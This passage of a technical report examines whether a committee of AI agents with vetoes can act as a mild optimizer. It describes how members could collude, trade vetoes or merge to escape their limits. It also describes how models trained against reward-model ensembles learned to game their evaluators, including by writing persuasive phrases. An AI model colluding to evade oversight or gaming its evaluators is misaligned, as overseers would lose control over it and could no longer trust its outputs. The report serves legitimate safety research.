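With n = 0.9, Unwanter's veto works as a budget of 3.3 bits, provided that Unwanter estimates p correctly. Like any such budget, it doesn't limit what else the committee does. The coin toss between two maximizers also scores low only before the coin lands. Afterwards, one maximizer pushes the probability of its own target as close to 1 as it can.

The sufficiency criterion gives a similar result. Once a plan is comfortably inside the band, the committee gains nothing by making T more likely, and above 0.9 a member vetoes the plan. But Planner never reaches a level of approval at which it stops trying for more, so the committee meets the criterion for the car but not for the vote.

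The committee fails on effort because all three members are maximizers, with no limit on how long Planner may search or how long the other two may spend checking its plans. Greater capability doesn't change that, and competition between Planner and the two voters gives all three a reason to think harder.

Whether the committee meets the behaviour and stability criteria depends on how Planner chooses. If it considers ordinary plans first and stops at the first one that is sure to pass, the committee may behave much like a slightly careless painter. If it searches all possible plans, it may well choose one that no painter would, such as building a maximizer. The vetoes don't rule this out, because neither voter objects to maximizers as such.

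| Criterion | Original committee | With plans drawn from a trusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Meets it for T, if the estimates are accurate | Same |
| Sufficiency | Meets it for T, but Planner always wants surer approval | Meets it for T |
| Behaviour | Depends on how Planner chooses | Meets it, within a factor of 1/A |
| Effort | Fails | Fails unless designers limit the number of draws and the time spent checking |
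| Stability | Depends on how Planner chooses | Rarely creates a maximizer, if the source rarely would |

*Mild optimization* calls for a design with an adjustable mildness setting that stays in force. Lowering n from 0.9 to 0.7 makes the committee fail more often but doesn't make its methods gentler, so n is not such a setting. In the repaired version, the choice of trusted source and the limit of 1/A do most of what a mildness setting should do.

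### Taking the committee apart

Bistagne has since added a note to the post, naming "disassembly risk" as the main criticism to expect. The note doesn't define the term, but a natural reading is that someone, perhaps one of the members, could separate the committee into its parts and use some without the others.

On that reading, the risk is serious. Without Unwanter, the committee approves any plan with p above 0.6, which makes it a satisficer that would accept the galaxy of pink cars. Without Wanter, it approves any plan with p below 0.9, including plans to ensure the car is never pink. Planner alone will carry out any plan. If somebody lets Wanter write its own plans, it becomes a maximizer for T that is already trained.

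This committee goes against a principle in *Mild optimization*, which recommends making each part of a system safe on its own, then assuming that part has a flaw and designing the rest to be safe anyway. The committee's parts are dangerous individually, and any safety comes from how they are arranged.

Bistagne responds by adding a later step that turns the committee into a modified learning problem. Bistagne considers this a much stronger approach to outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI an objective that captures what its designers want. If the step means training a single system to act as the whole committee would, that system would have no separate members to remove. But a system that learned only from the committee's votes could not distinguish a coin toss between two maximizers from one hurried coat of paint, since the committee approves both.

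## Whether a committee remains a committee as its members grow more capable

The committee's limits depend on Wanter and Unwanter voting separately. More capable members might find it better to bargain with their vetoes than to vote on one plan at a time. They could promise each other votes or build a single agent to act for all of them, and either arrangement might remove Unwanter's upper limit.

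### Vetoes and missing preferences

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a two-member group choosing a pizza. One member always prefers pepperoni to no pepperoni, the other always prefers mushrooms to no mushrooms, and both must approve any change. They will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for one with both. But they won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza, or the reverse.

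Economists call such preferences incomplete. The group keeps whichever topping it has, whereas an indifferent group would swap in either direction. Nobody can drain its money by leading it around a circle of trades, since it refuses every trade that leaves a member worse off. Wentworth argues that a unanimous committee can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite number of options. Financial markets are another example. Every trader can refuse a trade, and what the market does next depends on how earlier trades distributed the wealth.

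Giving pepperoni and mushroom equal utility would come close to describing this first group. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), a sequel, uses a harder case in which John and David share a pizza and rate five kinds.

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. If the committee's lack of a preference meant equal utility, anchovy would have to equal both mushroom and pepperoni, and those two would then equal each other. But both members prefer pepperoni, so no single utility function describes the pair.

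Neither post discusses Bistagne's committee, so applying them to it is original to this report. The committee has the same kind of gap. With w = 0.6 and n = 0.9, all three members prefer a plan with p = 0.75 to the null action. A plan with p = 0.95 is like anchovy, because Wanter ranks it above those two options and Unwanter ranks it below them.

### Trading vetoes in advance

Wentworth at first thought that a group like this wasted nothing. Nate Soares of MIRI disagreed in a conversation retold in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, and Wentworth came to agree with him.

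In a simplified version of the argument, John and David start with a mushroom pizza on half of all evenings and can swap it for anchovy, but John vetoes the swap. On the other half, they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni, but David vetoes that. If both give up their vetoes, they still eat anchovy half the time, but they eat pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half. John's average score rises from 1.5 to 2 and David's from 2 to 2.5.

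If the second kind of evening is three times as common, giving up both vetoes would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. When John and David sign the agreement, John gives up the veto for certain, but David does so only with a probability of one third. They then eat anchovy three-quarters of the time, as before, and each gains 0.25 on average.

The same method works whenever a group prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Some lottery will make B more likely and A less likely while leaving C's probability unchanged. If members keep agreeing to such lotteries, they eventually fill every gap in the group's preferences that matters, and a single utility function then describes the group. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group of maximizers has an incentive to become a single maximizer.

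They offer this as an intuitive argument and name several weak points. The members consider only the next swap when they vote, yet plan far ahead when they sign the agreement. The members might also expect different offers, in which case there may be no lottery that suits both, or they might fail to agree on how to share the gains.

### Whether anything forces the trade

The argument directly threatened a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) had already argued that no theorem proves the common claim that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, assumes complete preferences.

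In reply to Wentworth and Lorell, Thornley blamed the loss on vetoing trades one at a time. Suppose a shop will swap mushroom only for anchovy, and anchovy only for pepperoni. If they veto trades one at a time, John and David never trade away their mushroom pizza. But an agent that looks ahead can rule out any sequence of trades that does worse than another on one ranking and no better on the other, then choose freely among the rest. It will give up the mushroom pizza and still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. An agent that can't look ahead never learns what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change.

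Wentworth answered that a real agent may plan ahead without knowing which trades it will be offered. Thornley replied that such an agent can treat an uncertain trade as a gamble and apply the same rule.

Thornley seems right about a single agent, but a committee is different because each member has complete preferences. Once John and David have the anchovy pizza, Thornley's rule allows them to stop there, which would leave John with 1 instead of 2. John therefore wants David to promise to accept the second swap. David has good reason to promise this, since pepperoni is worth 2 to him and mushroom only 1. The members of a real committee can therefore gain from an agreement that a single agent with the same gaps in its preferences wouldn't need.

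Thornley also concedes that an agent with gaps in its preferences may not mind filling them. Its incomplete preferences would then be like satisficing, which is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

### Merging into one agent

If the members closed every gap, what would the resulting agent want? The economist John Harsanyi gave the standard answer. An arrangement is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off. Harsanyi's theorem says that when members share the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal agent maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities:

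$$U = w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2 + \dots + w_k U_k$$

The weights are fixed and never negative. They determine how much each member counts, and the theorem doesn't say what they should be.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that fixed weights are not enough when members hold different beliefs. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

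An even split gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which is a bet on the colour. No robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum can give them both an expected 27.

The robot has to change the weights as it learns. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent multiplies each member's initial weight by the probability which that member's beliefs gave to what the agent has since observed:

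$$w_i^{\text{new}} \propto w_i \, P_i(\text{observations})$$

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, and she gets the whole cake. The proof assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

A merger can also increase how hard a group pushes. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each agent as a probability distribution that gives more weight to the outcomes it favours. To merge agents, they multiply the distributions together, with an exponent β<sub>i</sub> for each member's influence, and rescale the result:

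$$P(o) \propto \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

One measure of an agent's welfare is the average logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the outcomes that occur. By this measure, two agents with different distributions can't both benefit from merging when there are only two possible outcomes, but all the merging agents can benefit when there are three or more.

In an original example of this, one agent gives a pink car a probability of 60 percent, a white one 39.99 percent and a blue one 0.01 percent. Another agrees about pink but swaps the figures for white and blue. Merged with equal influence, they give pink about 98 percent, and both are better off by this measure. Each agent's low probability for the other's second choice nearly eliminates that choice, so the merged agent favors pink much more strongly than either agent did alone.

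### Bargaining inside the three-member committee

Wanter and Unwanter want opposite things from any plan, but both can gain by avoiding the null action.

| | Planner | Wanter | Unwanter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null action | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Any plan | 1 | p | 1 − p | 2 |

Suppose first that they have one decision to make, agree about the odds and can bargain over p. The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the outcome with the largest product of their gains over having no deal. For Wanter and Unwanter, this product is:

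$$(p - 0.6)\bigl((1-p) - 0.1\bigr) = (p-0.6)(0.9-p)$$

It is largest at p = 0.75, halfway between w and n, where each gains 0.15. Adding Planner doesn't change this, since Planner gains 1 from any plan. Bargaining over a single decision therefore supports Bistagne's expectation that p will stay inside the band.

The committee needn't settle in the middle, though. If Wanter could first commit itself to vetoing anything below 0.89, Unwanter would still do better to accept 0.11 than to get 0.1 from the null action. Unwanter could also make a commitment like this in its own favor. If both made incompatible commitments, the committee would do nothing, which is at least safe.

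A full merger is worse. Let r be the probability that the committee carries out some plan. An agent that gave all three members equal weight would have this expected utility:

$$r\,(1 + p + 1 - p) + (1-r)(0 + 0.6 + 0.1) = 0.7 + 1.3r$$

The p's cancel, so the merged agent doesn't care whether T happens. It maximizes the chance that some plan runs, which was Planner's goal, and no other member is left to veto a plan. It could fill the galaxy with pink cars or permanently prevent any car from being pink.

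Unequal weights don't help. If Wanter counts even slightly more than Unwanter, the merged agent pushes p as close to 1 as it can, and if Unwanter counts more, it pushes p towards 0. Richard Ngo has made a similar point about two agents who value cake in proportion to its size. An agent maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities either gives all the cake to one of them or is indifferent to who gets it, in which case the smallest incentive can sway the result.

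Wanter and Unwanter would have good reason to refuse such a merger. Unwanter, for example, gets 0 when p = 1, which is less than it gets from the null action. Both would accept an agent instructed to keep p at 0.75. But that agent would have the kind of target the SatisfIA project studies, so the members would have had to solve the designers' original problem themselves.

### Trades between decisions

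The members can leave the band without merging. Suppose the committee has to vote on plans for two cars. The first stands in the rain, and the only available plan has a 0.5 chance of turning it pink. The second is in a dry garage, and the only available plan is certain to turn it pink. If they vote on each car separately, Wanter vetoes the first plan and Unwanter vetoes the second.

| What the committee does | Wanter's total | Unwanter's total |
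|---|---|---|
| Takes the null action twice | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Carries out p = 0.5, then p = 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Carries out p = 0.75 twice, if it could | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If their utilities add up across decisions, each member gains 0.3 by agreeing to approve both plans. This is the same agreement John and David made, and it is as good for the members as two plans in the middle of the band. Planner also gains, going from 0 to 2, so it has an incentive to arrange the deal.

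The band then limits only the average. Over four decisions, the members could agree to make T certain three times and impossible once, for an average of 0.75. All four plans are extreme, even though the veto on p > 0.9 was meant to rule out extreme plans.

The agreement needs some way to hold. After the first car, Unwanter can break its promise and veto the second plan, which gives it 0.1 instead of 0. Wanter would foresee this and refuse to start. But if the committee keeps getting pairs of cars like these, a broken promise can be costly. Let q be the chance that another pair follows each one, and suppose that Wanter never trades again after a broken promise. Unwanter gains 0.1 once by breaking its promise and loses 0.3 on every later pair, so it does better to keep its word if:

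$$0.3 \times \frac{q}{1-q} \ge 0.1, \qquad \text{that is, } q \ge \frac{1}{4}$$

A one-in-four chance of more work is enough. Designers could prevent this by using new members for each decision that care only about that decision, but they would have to be sure that training had produced such members.

Members with different beliefs may also both favor an extreme plan. Suppose Wanter thinks there is an 80 percent chance of rain tomorrow and Unwanter thinks there is a 20 percent chance. A plan could make T certain if it rains and impossible if it doesn't. Each member would then see a 0.8 chance of getting the outcome they want, whereas an ordinary plan with an agreed p of 0.75 gives Wanter 0.75 and Unwanter 0.25. When the members agreed about the odds, a coin toss between a maximizer and a minimizer was no better for them than an ordinary plan such as a hurried coat of paint. Betting on the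 weather instead, with the same two outcomes, is strictly better for both. More capable members would probably disagree less about the weather, so greater capability should help here.

### Whether capable agents would act as one

All these deals depend on members being able to rely on each other, which Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently capable AIs could do. In a 2022 essay that MIRI has since republished with changes as *AGI Ruin*, he argues that plans to play AIs off against each other stop working once the AIs can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. At that point, he says, any group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave as a single agent. He expects 20 superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out.

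This argument's main premises are that the AIs can all gain by cooperating, that they can predict or verify one another's behaviour well enough to trust a deal, and that humans can't do the same. Some critics reply that AIs with unrelated goals have no more reason to ally with each other than with people. Yudkowsky answers that the alliance would depend on the AIs' ability to model each other, not on similar goals.

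Eric Drexler, who has long argued for building advanced AI as a collection of separate services, made the opposite case in 2022 and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). In his design, competing AI systems propose and criticize plans, people choose among the plans with AI advice, specialized systems carry out the steps, and others monitor the results. Drexler argues that designers can choose conditions that make collusion a losing strategy even for a selfish superintelligence. He assumes they can control what information each system receives.

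Drexler claims that some useful arrangements of AIs would resist collusion, not that every group would be safe, so an example of a group that colludes doesn't refute him. Yudkowsky's claim covers any sufficiently intelligent group, which makes it much harder to establish. But knowing that a collusion-resistant arrangement exists isn't enough for a designer, who has to find one. The table compares Drexler's conditions with Bistagne's committee.

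| Condition that makes collusion harder | Does the committee meet it? |
|---|---|
| Many members | No, it has three |
| One refusal is enough to stop a scheme | Yes, for plans that need both votes |
| Different histories and opposed goals | The voters disagree about T, but all three can gain from running a plan |
| Limited communication | Bistagne doesn't specify this |
| Single decisions that others can't easily observe | Only if the designers don't reuse the members |
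| Little shared knowledge of the situation | Hard to arrange with such simple rules |

The committee does rather poorly as its members grow more capable. One reader who found Drexler's case convincing for large groups still expected two highly capable players in an unconstrained game to collude. The committee would be even weaker if all three members were copies of one model. Drexler accepts that several copies must sometimes count as a single source of information.

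The members' capabilities may also grow unevenly. *Coalitional agency*, an essay about agents made up of competing goals, suggests that an unintelligent part can keep its influence over much smarter ones if it secured that influence early. Unwanter's veto is this kind of influence, because the rules grant it from the start. A smarter Planner can't remove the veto by bargaining, but could make it worthless by proposing plans that Unwanter can't judge.

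The two sides disagree less about weaker systems. Yudkowsky has said that AIs of limited ability might well fail to cooperate, but he doubts they could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones. Drexler thinks systems limited to particular tasks could do a great deal, including designing defences and testing them against simulated attacks.

Yudkowsky has also granted that if two AIs had exactly opposite utility functions, at least one of them might have a reason not to cooperate, although he doubts that current training methods could produce such a pair. This exception fits Wanter and Unwanter unusually well, because their utilities are exactly opposite whenever a plan runs, and only the null action gives them a shared interest.

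Designers could remove that interest by lowering n to 0.6, so that the two members together lost nothing by taking the null action. If they agreed about the odds, they would then have nothing to trade, however many decisions they made. But the approval band would also have no width, so the committee would never approve a plan. The members' joint gain of 0.3 from acting makes the committee useful, but it also gives them something to bargain with.

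## Evidence from committees of learned models

Bistagne's committee is only a proposal, but developers already build systems in which several learned models judge the same output, usually to get better answers rather than milder behaviour. These systems are still relevant because some give each model something close to a veto, and researchers have measured what happens when an optimizer optimizes against that veto.

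### Giving each reward model a veto

A language model trained against one reward model eventually learns to exploit that model's errors. One remedy is to train several reward models and trust a high score only if they all give it. If R<sub>i</sub>(x) is the score that reward model i gives answer x, the cautious rule uses the lowest score:

$$R_{\min}(x) = \min_i R_i(x)$$

Any one member can now veto an answer by giving it a low score. Here are three invented answers with scores from three reward models:

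| Answer | True quality | Scores | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 6 | 6, 5, 6 | 5.7 | 5 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 2 | 12, 3, 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Bad answer that fools all three | 2 | 9, 8, 9 | 8.7 | 8 |

Ranking by the mean score places both bad answers above the good one. Ranking by the lowest score corrects this for the answer that one model overrates, but not for the answer that all three overrate.

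*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this rule on small language models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgment, and five much smaller ones learned to predict its preferences. The five used the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In the harder version of the test, a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, which is about how often human raters disagree.

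The language model then wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the committee picked the one it scored highest. With the lowest-score rule, true quality never declined as the number of answers grew, but with the mean it declined when the labels were noisy. Committees improved the final result over a single reward model by about 30 percent with clean labels and by up to 70 or 75 percent with noisy ones. When the researchers instead trained the language model against the committee, the lowest-score rule reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty stopped it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

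The veto didn't make the system optimize less, though. Picking the best of 12,500 answers departs from the original model by about 12 bits, whether one reward model ranks them or five do. The same amount of selection improved the answers more because the committee's score was a better proxy for their quality.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each one into a reward model five times, so they could compare committees built from one pretrained model with committees built from different ones. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the selected summaries above the original model's 85.3 percent of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3 percent with a committee of five from one pretrained model, and 90 percent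 with a committee of five from different ones. These committees used the mean score. The lowest-score rule did slightly better than the mean with smaller reward models on this task, but worse overall.

Even in the more varied committees, the reward models shared errors. After an assistant was trained against one such committee, about half of its answers were lists. Only about 8 percent of the answers in the human preference data were lists, and people had preferred them no more often than they had rejected them. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Summaries from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and contained fewer numbers. In each case the individual reward models rewarded the same change, so none would have vetoed it.

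Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that committees estimate uncertainty well for borderline answers but poorly for answers far from their training data. Optimization moves answers away from that data, where the members can all be wrong in the same way.

### Why more members may not help

Later work explains these results and mostly confirms them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a language model optimized against the average of n reward models from independent training runs approaches one optimized against the average of all possible runs. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Random errors therefore cancel out as n grows, but a bias that all the runs share remains.

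Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula for how many independent judges a committee of J judges is worth. If the judges' errors are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ, then:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5 between judges, five judges are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. Adding more judges can never raise this number above two.

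They also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Suppose every judge rates long answers three points too high. The scores would be the same if long answers were three points better, so distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence. This matters for Bistagne's committee because Wanter and Unwanter could agree perfectly about p and both be wrong.

More search makes a shared error more costly. If the errors in the committee's average score are light-tailed and v measures their spread, the winning answer among K candidates has an expected overestimate, beyond any error common to all K, of at most:

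$$\sqrt{2v \ln K}$$

Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 10,000 doubles this limit. A better committee has a smaller v, but its overestimate can still grow with the number of candidates.

Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of using five judges on 120 school maths problems, with 32 answers to each. The lowest-score rule picked a correct answer for about 11 percent of the problems and the plain mean for 10 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Committees beat single judges by about 3 percentage points on average. The test was small, and the model that wrote the answers was weak, producing at least one correct answer for only 41 percent of the problems.

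In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on school maths and rewarded it according to how confidently an evaluator answered "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. The evaluator didn't see the true answer. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, but when training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write things like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

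A committee of four evaluators made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. This is also evidence against vetoes, because the committee averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities, which gave each evaluator something close to a veto. If three evaluators give an answer a 99 percent chance of being correct and the fourth gives it a 1 in 10,000 chance, the ordinary average is 74 percent, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of about 10 percent. The model still found wrong answers that most of the evaluators endorsed. Showing the evaluator the true answer for just 1 percent of the problems largely prevented the collapse, which fits Afrin and Shihab's proof that only outside evidence reveals shared errors.

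### Doing nothing when the members disagree

Committees can also treat disagreement as a reason not to act. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical questions, with two other models as judges. Averaging the judges' scores gave 0.307 on a health benchmark, worse than the 0.339 from the best single judge. Ignoring the roughly 5 percent of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised the result to 0.347. The lowest-score rule counts disagreement against an answer, whereas here the model learns nothing from the disputed answers, so ignoring them is a kind of null action.

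Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, turn abstention into a formal guarantee. Their method combines k models, at least s of which are assumed to be safe, without knowing which ones. It needs to be able to draw outputs from each model and calculate how probable each model makes any given output. It then works like this:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
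2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives this output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

For example, suppose three models propose ways to paint a car pink. A and B are ordinary, but C always proposes to fill the galaxy with pink cars. With s = 2 and R = 5, these are the results (figures for the ordinary plans are rounded):

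| Plan | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance of acceptance when drawn | Final chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tin of paint | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 60% | 46% |
| One hurried coat | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 60% | 46% |
| Fill the galaxy with pink cars | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1 | 3 in a million | 2 in a million |
| Abstain | | | | | 8% |

Picking one of the three models at random would have selected C's plan, which fills the galaxy, a third of the time. Consensus sampling almost always rejects that plan because the other two models were very unlikely to propose it.

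Let U be any set of unsafe outputs. Take the s models that are least likely to produce something in U, and let ū be their average probability of doing so. The method's own probability of producing something in U is then at most R times as large:

$$P(\text{result in } U) \le R\,\bar{u}$$

In the example, the chance of filling the galaxy is therefore at most 5 in a million. This is the quantilizer's guarantee with R in place of 1/q and the s safest models in place of one trusted source. As with the quantilizer, nobody has to define U in advance.

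The guarantee depends on the assumption about how many models are safe. If B were corrupted in the same way as C, two models would propose the galaxy plan, and the method would carry it out 97 percent of the time. Setting s to 1 would protect against this, because a single honest model could then block the plan. But it would also let a single malicious model block every ordinary plan by giving it a probability of zero. Kalai and colleagues can limit how often the method abstains only when more than half of the models are safe and those models often give the same outputs similar probabilities.

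The method requires the models to overlap, which severely restricts its use for long answers. Suppose two harmless models each choose every word at random from ten options, nine of which they share. They overlap by 90 percent on one word, but by only about 1 part in 38,000 on a 100-word answer, so the method would almost always abstain. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary language models may overlap very little, and they consider the method better suited to short, tightly specified answers.

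They tested the method on 30 image prompts. One of the three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in its images, where a person couldn't see it. The method never returned any of these images. It abstained on 37 percent of the prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. However, the test was easy because the two honest sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the dishonest source gave its own image a probability of 1, which made it very conspicuous.

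Abstention has much the same purpose as Bistagne's null action, and both designs assume that doing nothing is safe. But in Bistagne's committee, the null action also affects the members' payoffs. Planner gets nothing from it, so it searches for a way around the vetoes, and the other two members jointly lose enough from it to make bargaining worthwhile. In consensus sampling, the models only supply probabilities, and the guarantee holds whatever probabilities the unsafe ones supply. The user can still weaken the guarantee by trying again after every abstention, since ten attempts with R = 5 give the same protection as one with R = 50.

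### A single model with a veto

A separate model can also veto an agent's actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that estimates an action's probability of harm and blocks the action if that probability may be too high. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they describe a broader design called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it and could act as such a guardrail. Unlike Planner, Scientist AI would have no goal that depended on whether a plan went ahead.

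The predictor can't be sure which theory of the world is true, so the idea is to look for a cautious theory that is still plausible. In a simple version, the guardrail keeps every theory τ whose probability, given the data D, is at least some cut-off c. It allows action a only if the most pessimistic of these theories puts the risk at or below a limit ε:

$$\max_{\tau:\; P(\tau \mid D) \,\ge\, c} P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

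If the true theory is among those kept, the true risk of any allowed action is at most ε. A low enough cut-off makes it likely that the true theory is kept. If the true theory starts with probability w, the chance that its probability ever falls below δw is at most δ. With w = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, a cut-off of 0.001 has at least a 90 percent chance of never excluding the true theory.

For example, suppose a theory with a probability of 99 percent gives a new paint a 1 in 10,000 chance of poisoning someone, and a theory with a probability of 1 percent gives it a 30 percent chance. The weighted average is about 0.3 percent, which would pass a limit of 1 percent. The guardrail blocks the paint anyway, because the pessimistic theory is well above the cut-off.

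A single plausible theory that predicts harm can therefore block an action, much as a single reward model can under the lowest-score rule. The assumptions are demanding, since the true theory must be among those considered, the probabilities must be accurate, and somebody must define harm. A neural network would only approximate the calculation, and an agent that searched many plans could find one whose risk the network underestimated. The limit applies to each action separately, so small risks can add up over many actions.

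Such a guardrail limits harm that designers have specified. For example, the extra voter could reject plans to crash the stock market. But the agent isn't mild in other respects, because the guardrail doesn't limit how hard it pursues its goal. It could still repaint the car forever if repainting was harmless.

### Committees that raise capability

Vetoes can also make a system much more capable. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) describes a committee that resembles Bistagne's. A proposer suggests several solutions, critics veto the ones that look wrong, and a comparator judges the remaining ones in pairs. The solution that wins the most comparisons is the committee's answer. If the critics veto every solution, the committee fails to answer.

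The committee was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for which hidden tests check each proposed fix. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, solved 67.0 percent of the problems on a single attempt. Given eight attempts, it produced at least one working fix for 79.0 percent. The committee, which couldn't see the hidden tests, solved 76.4 percent, achieving 78 percent of the possible gain over a single attempt.

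The analysis explains when this works. Let α be the chance that a proposal is useful, β the chance that a critic rejects a bad one, and ½ + σ the chance that the comparator prefers a useful proposal to a bad one. With k proposals, m critics for each and r votes on each pair, the chance of error at one step is at most:

$$(1-\alpha)^k + k^2 (1-\beta)^m e^{-2r\sigma^2}$$

The first term is the chance that no useful proposal appears, and the second is an upper bound on the chance that the committee fails to recognize one. Repeated votes can make a weak comparator reliable. If it is right 60 percent of the time, the majority of 101 independent votes is right about 98 percent of the time. This requires the comparator to be better than chance on each pair. If it usually prefers a bad fix on some pair, a majority vote makes the wrong choice more likely. The formula also assumes that critics never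 reject a useful proposal.

The experiments support the importance of good judges. With another model's proposals held fixed, giving the comparator access to the surrounding code raised the success rate from 67.0 to 69.6 percent. A badly matched comparator could make results worse than having no committee. Judges also can't pick a solution that nobody proposed, and in 89 percent of the main committee's failures, none of the eight fixes worked. Doubling the number of attempts to 16 raised the ceiling on the success rate only from 79.0 to 79.2 percent.

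Committees can also combine different models. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a verifier chose among fixes from three models and solved 78.2 percent of the same benchmark, compared with 76.8 percent for the best of the three. Choosing a correct fix whenever one was available would have solved 84.4 percent.

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, give a simple rule for when such a mixture helps. Let M be the average quality of the members' answers, O the average quality of the best answer in each group, and μ the quality of the best single model. A judge that captures a share s of the gap between M and O beats the best model when:

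$$s > \frac{\mu - M}{O - M}$$

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, the average model solved 76.1 percent, so the judge had to close more than 8 percent of the gap. It closed about 25 percent.

Maryanskyy and colleagues also compared ways of combining answers on 42 tasks. A varied team beat a single model 81 percent of the time when judges picked one answer, about half the time when the team took a majority vote, and 18 percent of the time when a model blended the answers into one. Independent judges later found the same pattern, but with much smaller differences. Blending mostly produced worse answers here, even though it might look like the gentler way to combine models.

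### Limiting the members or limiting the whole

In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue for building capable systems out of deliberately limited agents. Each agent would have a narrow job and limits on what it could see, which tools it could use and how much it could compute. For example, no single agent in a company's AI assistant should have access to private data, untrusted web pages and outside communication at once. The position paper compares such systems to firms and scientific communities, whose members can do together what none of them could do alone. Hyland and colleagues accept some loss of general capability in exchange for systems that are easier to check and repair.

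This is close to the effort criterion, applied to each member. But limits on members don't automatically limit the whole. On SWE-bench, a committee built from a small model scored 76.4 percent, matching the published score of Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, a much stronger model. Hyland and colleagues want their systems to be competent as a whole, so they might welcome this. A designer who wants a mild system would also have to limit what the members can achieve together.

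Hyland and colleagues warn that the limits could fail if an unrestricted agent coordinates the others, because the system is then in effect a single powerful agent again. They suggest giving coordinators narrow instructions, or using several that check one another. Planner comes close to being an unrestricted coordinator, since it alone writes the plans and has no limit on its search.

Whether a committee is mild therefore depends more on what its vetoes remove than on how many there are. Critics in the software committee reject fixes that look likely to fail, so their vetoes push the system toward its goal, whereas Unwanter rejects plans that are too likely to succeed. Mildness also depends on how far the committee can move away from a source that people trust. The table shows the most that each design can raise the probability of any particular output.

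| System | Most by which an output can become likelier | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 12,500 answers by lowest score | 12,500 times | The original language model |
| Training against several reward models | No fixed limit | The original language model |
| Consensus sampling with R = 5 | 5 times | The average of the s models least likely to produce it |
| Software committee with eight fixes | 8 times | The model that proposes fixes |
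| Bistagne's original committee | No limit | Any trusted source |

By this measure, the software committee is fairly mild when it chooses once among eight finished fixes, even though it is much better at its job than the model that proposes them. Its critics make it more capable, while the small number of proposals limits how far it can depart from that model. If people have reason to trust the model, this is the combination a quantilizer is meant to achieve.

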